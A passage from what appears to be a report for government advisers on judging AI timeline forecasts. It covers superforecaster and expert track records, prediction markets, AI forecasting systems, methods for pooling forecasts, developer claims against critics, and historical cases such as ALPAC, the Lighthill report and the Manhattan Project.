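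Asking about votes was sensible, because nobody can measure "rapid progress" directly and a later vote gives the institute an answer to score forecasts against. The choice of scenarios is harder to defend. Even the slow one included household robots that make coffee and AI that can do about half of all day-long freelance programming jobs, so experts who expected less had no lower option.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

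The best test of experts against superforecasters began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve. Four of these were about AI, and both experts and superforecasters had thought all four outcomes unlikely.

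| What AI achieved | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The actual score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The actual score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The actual score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

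The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI, but part of their advantage may just be a habit of expecting their own field to advance quickly. Climate experts also expected more progress than superforecasters did on green technology, where both groups were too optimistic and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against a median forecast of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

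Individual forecasters did not beat either of two mechanical rules, assuming no change or extending the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. An adviser should therefore prefer a group's median to a favourite expert's forecast, and present a simple trend projection alongside it.

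The institute also looked for a link between accuracy on these short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risks, and found correlations close to zero. The two groups disagree widely about those risks. Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster in the tournament gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. Good short-run scores are a reason to trust someone on similar questions, such as next year's benchmark results, but they don't show which group's extinction estimate is more accurate.

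More recent forecasts have missed in the same direction. In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected AI to solve 33% of the hard problems in a programming benchmark by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out in a comment under that post that the model solved five of only 15 problems, so the score exaggerates the error somewhat. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was measured at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

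The panel's most striking miss was in mathematics. In 2025 it estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven problems in 2000, and only one had been solved by the time of the survey. The median estimate was 60%, with a quarter of the experts below 30% and another quarter above 81%. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, settled the question in November 2026, fourteen years before the deadline.

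On its face, the 60% forecast was reasonable, since the event did happen, but its implied timing was worse. Spread evenly over the fifteen years to 2040, 60% gives each year only 4%, which would have made a solution by November 2026 very unlikely. Much later forecasts were no better. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

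A 5% event happens one time in twenty, so a single surprise is weak evidence against a forecaster, but a run of surprises in the same direction is much stronger evidence. This run gives an adviser good reason to think that the panel's AGI dates are more likely to be too late than too early. The adviser can't tell from it by how many years, because a benchmark or a theorem is much narrower than the work of every office profession. The panellists have revised their views only slightly. Among experts who answered both in mid-2025 and in spring 2026, the average expected impact of AI by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a scale where 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and 9 is the technology of a millennium.

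### Forecasting platforms

On a prediction market such as Polymarket or Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents means traders put the chance at about 70%. Manifold works the same way with play money. Metaculus users submit probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines them and scores each user once the outcome is known. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, one of the site's most cited questions is about the arrival of AGI.

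Grace and colleagues report that the Metaculus median for AGI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Every platform question needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for what counts as a yes. As first worded, the Metaculus question required a single system that could pass a long adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and score highly on tests of knowledge and programming. This is stricter than the Forecasting Research Institute's definition because it includes physical work, but looser because it has no requirement about cost or about beating professionals in every occupation.

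| Source | What has to exist | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2025 | One system that passes tests of conversation, assembly, knowledge and programming | 2031 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | A commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work | About 2057 (2050 if AGI comes this century) |
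| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2116 |

An adviser who turns to formal models will also find a wide spread of dates. The models that Grace and colleagues compare have medians from 2052 to beyond the year 3000.

Forecasting platforms have no track record on questions like AGI, but they have one on almost everything else. In October 2026 a team led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University published an analysis of 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes its central result, that events with a forecast probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time. Forecasters call this calibration. The forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026),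 a Russian-language report on the analysis. As the event approached, users mainly got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

The platforms also consistently overestimated the chance of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chance of events connected with elections. Technology covers much more than AI, so this result can be consistent with the tournament, where forecasters underestimated AI but overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture. An adviser who lowered every AI forecast because platforms overestimate technology in general would probably make them less accurate.

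An earlier version of the paper by Gilead's team, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future may be knowable "earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract instead stresses that platforms provide no certainty about individual events. The added caution is appropriate for AGI, because the questions in the analysis ran from hours to years, while AGI forecasts run for decades. A trader who bets on 2050 also has to tie up money for a quarter of a century, and so has little incentive to correct a wrong price.

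Forecasts can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, points out that someone who gives every sports team a 50% chance of winning is perfectly calibrated but has told us nothing. Suppose a government follows 100 new technologies, of which 20 will arrive on schedule. One forecaster gives each a 20% chance. Another gives an 80% chance to 20 technologies, of which 16 arrive on schedule, and a 5% chance to the other 80, of which 4 do. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps the government decide what to prepare for.

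The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.16 and the second 0.07. By this measure, Decker found that prediction markets consistently beat the alternative forecasts, except for sports betting odds. Decker also found that extra money flowing into a market did not make it more accurate in the short run, so heavy trading is a poor reason to trust a price.

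Prices can also overshoot on scientific questions. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* describes a Polymarket contract on whether the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic in 2026. The market had about $14 million in it. After news of an outbreak on a cruise ship in May, the price implied a 19% chance, but it later fell to 5%. A forecast that a minister requests the morning after an AI accident could be inflated in the same way.

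### AI forecasters

Since 2026 an adviser has also been able to ask an AI for a forecast that is about as good as a skilled human's, at least on short-run questions. One specialised system, Cassi AI's, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the estimates of several language models.

AI forecasting improved quickly. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of AI systems on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test of AI forecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

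Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this claim because the institute compares ever-improving machines with human forecasts it last collected in 2024. Good Judgment, the company that selects superforecasters, has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that the comparison grows less reliable with time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, points out that ForecastBench gives its entrants the current market price on questions from prediction markets. Of 527 entrants, none beat that price once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, and 442 did worse. The superforecasters' median did not beat it either. Parity on these questions may therefore mean only that the best humans and the best machines both stay close to the price.

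Some earlier claims that AI had matched human forecasters came from tests on questions that had already been resolved. Metaculus distrusts these tests in its review *AI forecasting in 2026*, because information about the outcome can leak into what the AI reads. Metaculus' own tournaments are more convincing, since professional forecasters and bots compete on questions that are still open. In the second quarter of 2025, the best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points a question. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* put the gap in spring 2026 at 1.25 points, too small to distinguish from chance. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest that August. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these agents, but had written a year earlier that such systems could not compete with the best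 humans.

But advisers often need to know what will happen if the government adopts a policy. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year before Alexander's article of November 2026, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Even an accurate conditional forecast may mislead. Suppose an AI system predicts that serious AI accidents are more likely in countries that pass strict AI laws. That could be true simply because countries pass such laws when they see accidents coming, not because the laws cause accidents. To find out whether AI can tell if a policy causes an outcome or merely accompanies it, researchers at the institute are using a strategy game that they can replay many times with a single change, which is impossible with real countries.

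AI forecasters also seem to share human forecasters' weakness at predicting AI progress, as the 5% for a Millennium problem shows, and nobody has been able to score them on questions that run for decades. Their immediate use is on small questions that a government could never afford to give to a team of superforecasters. An adviser could ask for the chance that a given benchmark result, chip shipment or safety incident will occur within six months, and update the answers every week.

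### Combining the forecasts

Suppose five experts accept the same definition of AGI and put the chance that it will exist by 2035 at 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 80%. The average is 31%, and the median, or middle answer, is 10%. A third method is to average the log-odds. Each probability *p* is converted into ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero at 50%, far below zero for very unlikely events and far above zero for very likely ones. This gives −3.89, −2.94, −2.20, 0.41 and 1.39, which average −1.45. Converting back with 1/(1 + e^1.45) gives 19%.

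So the same five answers support a headline of 10%, 19% or 31%. The rules also respond differently when one expert changes their mind.

| Rule | Original answers | The 2% becomes 0.01% | The 10% becomes 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 31% | 31% | 41% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Average log-odds | 19% | 8% | 28% |

The median ignores how extreme the outer answers are, so one wild guess has little effect on it. But when the experts split into two camps, the median falls within the larger one, and one expert switching camps can move it by 50 points. Averaging log-odds gives great weight to confident answers. This is useful if the confidence has a basis but dangerous otherwise, because a single answer of 0% would make the result zero whatever the others said. The simple average of the probabilities suits an adviser who thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to have the right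 picture of AI progress, and it is the natural choice for calculating expected loss.

None of these rules can show that the experts are split into two camps. Three experts average about 6% and the other two average 70%, with nobody in between. The average would be the same if all five had said 31%. But because there are two camps, evidence that proved one right would move the forecast to about 6% or about 70%, so it would be worth the government paying for a test that might settle the matter.

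Real panels are often divided this way. Murphy and colleagues estimate that disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for 49%. A quarter of the panel expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. The median for the Millennium problem was 60%, which also lay between a large group who thought a solution quite likely and another who thought it quite unlikely.

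Pooling can also count the same opinion twice. If an AI forecaster reads the Metaculus median before it answers, combining its forecast with that median adds little information. Dates are harder to pool well than probabilities, because an expert who thinks AGI will never come has no date to average. It is safer to ask everyone for the probability that AGI will arrive by each of a few fixed years, pool those figures, and attach the individual answers. In the example above, the minister would then see the pooled 31% and also that three experts gave 10% or less and two gave 60% or more.

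## Weighing claims by developers and by their critics

Pooling forecasts ignores who made them. This is a poor way to handle forecasts from the heads of AI companies, who know things about their own systems that survey respondents can't, but who also gain when people believe them. Their critics usually have less to gain commercially but also have less information, and some have spent years on a rival approach to AI. Governments have followed each side before, and enough time has passed to judge those decisions.

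### What developers know and what bends their forecasts

A company has usually tested its next model well before the public can use it. It also measures how much its own staff rely on AI and knows how much computing power it plans to buy. Outsiders have to guess at these things. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and could not tell whether any company had carried out a much larger training run than the one behind GPT-4.5, which had been released a year earlier. Their best guess was that none had, but they were very uncertain.

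The closest outside look at a developer so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

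The main measurement was an index of benchmark scores, which had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. The public cannot check much of the other evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Publishing it might not have settled the matter, since METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

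Developers also have reasons to sound optimistic. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion during 2025, while its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion. Investors who pay that much are counting on future growth, as are engineers who accept shares as part of their salary. Developers have policy aims too. Anthropic included its best-known forecast in its recommendations for the White House's AI action plan. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen accuses some of the executives who warn about AI of wanting regulation that would keep out new competitors.

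Even when a developer's staff are sincere, they are a selected group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI researchers think AGI is close. Half of those 100 join a leading company because they want to work on AGI, and 5% of the other 900 also join. The company then has 50 believers and 45 others, so most of its researchers hold a view that only 10% of the field holds, even though no one has learned anything new.

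Developers can also understate their progress. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate of just under two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

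The gap between the two versions was small and may have been ordinary caution. But a company that gains from sounding close to AGI when it talks to investors may gain from sounding further away when it reports on its own danger thresholds, so an adviser needs to know who the claim was meant for.

### What bends the critics

Most critics judge AI by the models they can use and by published studies, which may be a year behind what developers are testing. A critic may also have a rival research programme. LeCun, who doubts that language models will reach AGI, has founded a company to develop an alternative. He may well be right, but he has a stake in the answer, as Sam Altman does at OpenAI. A critic who has told audiences for years that AI is overhyped will also find it embarrassing to change position.

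None of this shows that a forecast is wrong, but it helps an adviser identify which parts need support from other sources. In the two best-known cases where a government followed AI's sceptics, the sceptics were largely right about the technology's near future, and the problems came from the conclusions people drew from that.

### Machine translation in the United States, 1966

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, predicted that machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years. American agencies wanted to read Soviet science and spent about $20 million on machine translation research over the following decade.

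The most serious dissenter, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, was one of the first people to work on machine translation full time. In 1960 he argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen". A reader knows that the pen must be a playpen because a box does not fit inside a writing pen, but Bar-Hillel thought nobody could give a computer the endless supply of such facts that translation requires.

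By 1964 the agencies paying for the research were worried too, and set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. It concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much, and that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of it being useful. It also found no shortage of human translators. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the committee did not advocate spending on further machine translation research. The committee did want money for tools to help human translators and for the study of language. The covering letter of ALPAC (1966) states that the evidence led all the members to the same conclusions, so officials received no minority opinion with the report.

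In *ALPAC*, the historian Hutchins (1996) holds that the report of that name ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years and persuaded the public and other scientists that the field was hopeless. For years, people kept quiet about their interest in it. Pangeanic, a translation company, considers the damage partly exaggerated, since some American projects continued.

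ALPAC's forecast was accurate if "useful" machine translation had to be as good as a human translator's work. By a looser standard it was already wrong in 1966, because the US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission had systems whose clumsy output satisfied many readers who needed information quickly. The committee had also looked mainly at the needs of American agencies, but Canada had to publish in two languages and was using a computer to translate its weather forecasts by 1977. Hutchins's *Machine Translation* describes a wider revival of research in the 1980s.

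The loss of funding for machine translation may have delayed progress by less than twenty years. The methods that eventually worked well learned from huge collections of translated text, and in 1966 neither the digital text nor the computers to process it existed. The damage to the field's reputation is harder to excuse, because none of the committee's evidence showed that machine translation would never work.

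### The Lighthill report in Britain, 1973

In 1972, Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI. Some scientists had written to him that human-level general intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill compared these predictions with the forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s and found that no part of the field had produced the impact its researchers had promised.

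Lighthill's main technical argument was the "combinatorial explosion". When a program searches through possible moves or steps of reasoning, the number of combinations multiplies with every step. With 10 options at each step, looking 3 steps ahead means checking 1,000 combinations, and looking 10 steps ahead means checking 10 billion. He concluded that methods that solved toy problems would fail on real ones. He approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain, but saw little future for the work meant to connect the two, especially general-purpose robots.

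This was an attack on Donald Michie, whose team at Edinburgh had built Freddy, a robot that could pick parts out of a heap and assemble a toy car. Michie replied in print and joined John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, in a televised debate with Lighthill. In a 1974 review of the report, McCarthy argued that Lighthill had left out the field's actual subject, how intelligence works, whether in a brain or a machine. He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start and that much of their work was about avoiding it. He conceded that the field had serious faults, including a habit of making a computer do something for the first time and announcing it without learning anything general.

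In 1968 both men had bet the chess player David Levy that a computer would beat him within ten years, and Levy won the bet in 1978. Lighthill was right about the 1980s, when nothing like a general intelligence appeared. But he was an outsider who had spent little time on the subject, and his argument about search did not rule out programs that learn which options to ignore.

The sums were small by later standards, mostly one council's grants to a few universities. Robotics at Edinburgh lost its support and AI research shrank to a handful of departments. Lighthill has traditionally been blamed for this British "AI winter". In 2020 the historian Jon Agar revised that account, showing that the council had steered the supposedly independent report from the beginning, and that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. So what looked like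 a forecast was partly a view about what science is for. Britain kept some expertise but ran down a leading research group, and within ten years the government wanted the lost expertise back.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and the race it started

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented foreign visitors with a ten-year plan for "fifth generation" computers, which would reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate languages. A new institute under Kazuhiro Fuchi began work in 1982. It bet on logic programming, in which people give a computer facts and rules and it works out the consequences, and on hardware that did many such steps at once. Japan's computer manufacturers were wary of a project so different from their products, and the government ended up paying for it.

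Foreign experts were often less sceptical than the Japanese firms. In a 1983 book about the project, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned Americans that Japan could take the lead in computing. Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and had helped found companies that sold them.

Britain responded with the Alvey Programme, proposed by a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom. The government accepted the forecast of a Japanese threat but made firms pay half the cost of their own research. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA used the same threat to win money for its Strategic Computing Initiative. The computer scientists Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman objected in 1984 that AI fails in situations its designers did not foresee, and that battles consist largely of such situations.

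| Programme | Money | What it was meant to produce | What it delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | About ¥54 billion (roughly $400 million) | Computers that reason, converse and translate | Fast parallel machines for logic programs, with almost no buyers |
| Alvey, 1983–1988 | About £350 million, of which £200 million was public | A competitive British industry in advanced computing | Much joint research by firms and universities, but no clear gain in competitiveness |
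| Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | A self-driving scout vehicle, an electronic co-pilot and a naval planning system | Partial prototypes and advances in parallel computing and computer vision |

All three programs were overreactions by the first section's table of errors, because the machine intelligence they prepared for did not arrive. Ordinary computer chips also improved so quickly that Japan's specialized machines had little advantage by the time they were ready. But the programs did have benefits. Japan trained a generation of researchers, and the official evaluation of Alvey in 1991 credited it with getting British firms and universities to work together. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, whose 2002 history of Strategic Computing is the standard account, conclude that the program missed its central goal of machine intelligence but did much to advance the underlying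 technologies. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, funded partly by Strategic Computing, built a van that a small neural network learned to steer. Neural networks attracted little attention at the time, but they are much closer to today's AI than the expert systems that attracted most of it.

The American and British governments were reacting mainly to Japan's announcement, and neither had good evidence that Japan's approach would work. They had largely taken the forecast from Japan, so heavy spending by all three governments on similar ideas was not independent confirmation, though it may have looked like it.

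In all five cases the sceptics had the better forecast for the next ten years. But all five decisions were made when computers were millions of times weaker than today's, so they don't show that AI's optimists are always wrong. Recent forecasts by developers are better evidence, and several can now be checked.

### Scoring today's developers

Company heads mostly forecast in interviews, so their wording is loose. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes several of them. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) records what Altman said about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Anthropic is the only company with an official forecast date, according to a late-2025 analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The source for the forecast by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, is *AI 2027*,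 a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), late 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | The first AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partly met |
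| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" be writing essentially all code | March 2026 | Too vague to score |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Measures of AI progress during 2025 | End of 2025 | About 65% of the forecast pace |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
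| Altman, early 2025 | AGI "probably" developed | January 2029 | Not yet due |
| Hassabis, by April 2025 | AGI within five years | About 2030 | Not yet due |

Altman's forecast was partly right because coding agents became popular in 2025, while agents that book trips or manage budgets attracted few users. Amodei never made clear whose code his forecasts about programming covered. The forecasts were also a poor measure of progress because, as Redwood Research points out, AI was probably writing most of the code at Anthropic when employees there estimated that it sped up their work by only 20–40%.

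A later figure has the same weakness. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but cautioned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa argued that if coding took half of an engineer's time, and every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double output. An eightfold rise therefore means that the proportions changed, perhaps because engineers now try out many more ideas in code. The figure doesn't show how many of those ideas are good. Kwa was giving his own view, and others at METR disagree.

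The misses were mostly about timing. Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it happened in six to eighteen. Anthropic made its forecast about two years ahead, so the rule would give a date anywhere from early 2027 to early 2031. Extending the rule this far is questionable, because it comes from much shorter and easier forecasts.

*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions to be scored in more detail. It predicted that the best result on one programming test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the result reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this to about 75% as more data came in by July 2026. An event that the scenario placed in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen in about December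 2027 at 65% of the pace and in August 2027 at 75%.

The *AI 2027* team graded its own predictions, though it published the individual results. The team had also roughly expected events to run behind the scenario. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander described the scenario as something like 80th percentile for speed. Kokotajlo's own median had already slipped to 2028 and others on the team had later dates, so readers who took 2027 as the group's central forecast misunderstood its claim.

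### Forecasters who changed their minds

The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, because the length of tasks that AI could complete was doubling faster than expected (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

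METR's assessment of Anthropic moved Lifland, Halstead and colleagues much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they all forecast that, without a deliberate slowdown, 2027 will probably bring a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They estimated that METR's figures imply AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their own model, less than three months old, had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance.

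Others also moved their forecasts earlier. In mid-2025, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argued that AGI was not close because models could not learn on the job as people do. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that Paul Christiano sees a risk of an AI takeover within a year. Mowshowitz also thinks forecasts should move earlier, but he worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

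Several well-known forecasters changed their minds in the same fortnight, and an adviser should count these changes mostly as one piece of evidence. METR's assessment was the largest single influence on the AI Futures Project, and Mowshowitz treats the other changes as responses to it as well. The assessment's central figure is 2, but it could be 1.3 or 3. The AI Futures Project's record also shows that a careful group's median can move by several years within twelve months, so a policy should not depend on one of these medians being right.

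Sceptics have had to adjust too. Redwood Research's analysis put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at only 6%. To make Anthropic's forecast easier to test, Redwood worked out that AI would first have to automate research engineering almost completely by December 2026. The AI Futures Project's new dates imply that AI has not got that far, so Anthropic will probably miss its date. But in the same analysis, Redwood extended an existing trend to predict that AI would complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Todd notes that AI reached this level in April, about eight months early.

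### Do governments listen to the wrong people?

In 2025 the writer Eryk Salvaggio charged that policymakers act as if AGI were imminent because companies tell them so, even though most researchers disagree. There was evidence for his claim about researchers. In a survey published that March by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That judgement covers one route to AGI and does not include an estimate of when AGI will arrive.

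Fisher and Severini make a related complaint, but about deference to AI experts in general, including academic computer scientists. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, responded within two weeks to a statement by AI scientists and executives about the risk of extinction, and treated it as the view of all experts. Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about whether AGI will transform society mostly because they hold different beliefs about how technology has changed history, and that technical training gives nobody special authority on that history. They want governments to hear from a wider range of experts.

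Insiders have predicted AI's near-term abilities more accurately than most researchers. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to foresee such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". A government that had ignored the companies and followed the median researcher would have been wrong by about 28 years.

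But Todd's results do not justify deferring to developers on everything. He and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Developers are no better placed than economists to judge how quickly hospitals will reorganise, and the historians whom Fisher and Severini want to include can help with such questions. It seems reasonable to give considerable weight to developers' claims about what their next models will do, allowing for delays, and much less to their claims about how the economy will respond.

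### Checking a developer claim

A government adviser can ask four questions about a developer's forecast.

1. Is it dated? Altman's statement that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 could hardly have failed. The adviser should ask for a probability by a fixed day, and for something that ought to happen sooner if the forecast is right.
2. Is it defined? In 2023 Amodei thought that a model which could pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation might be two or three years away. In 2025 the forecast was again about two years, but for systems that outdo Nobel Prize winners. Critics saw a date that kept slipping, but the two forecasts described different machines.
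3. Was it costly to make? Telling investors that AGI is near costs a company little. Telling a regulator that a model has crossed a danger threshold can bring restrictions, so it deserves more belief. Bets, and spending that would be wasted if the forecast failed, also count in its favour.
4. Can others see the data? In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the danger from automated research was very low. If the data must stay secret, someone without a stake should examine them and be free to disclose how far the conclusion rests on what the public cannot see.

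## Getting dissenting forecasts before the decision-maker

A president or prime minister seldom hears a forecast directly from the person who made it. Committees, officials and friends pass it on, and any of them can delay it or leave out the reasoning. Early in the Second World War, a sound argument that an atomic bomb was possible took about a year and a half to reach Roosevelt. In the late 1950s, incorrect forecasts of a huge Soviet missile force reached the White House and the newspapers within weeks.

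### The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1942

At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. This releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Physicists soon saw that this might make a bomb, but some of the most eminent doubted that anyone could build one. Only one uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, and it is extremely hard to separate from the rest. Niels Bohr thought separating it would mean turning the United States into one huge factory, as Ord recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) quotes Enrico Fermi, who was trying to produce a chain reaction at Columbia University, as seeing "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939.

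The physicist Leo Szilard was more worried. He and Eugene Wigner drafted a letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, and the economist Alexander Sachs, who knew Roosevelt, took it to the White House in October. Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the government's standards laboratory. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Academy in World War II*, Roosevelt chose government scientists because the subject was secret and because his administration and the wider scientific community had little confidence in each other. The committee's first report mentioned a bomb as a possibility, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. The government made its first payment, $6,000, in February 1940.

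Briggs's caution was defensible at that point. The Nuclear Museum's *Early Government Support* (2014) lists American isolationism and the small chance of success among the reasons for the lack of urgency. Fermi and Szilard's experiments were also meant to lead to a reactor, which would be far too big to use as a bomb.

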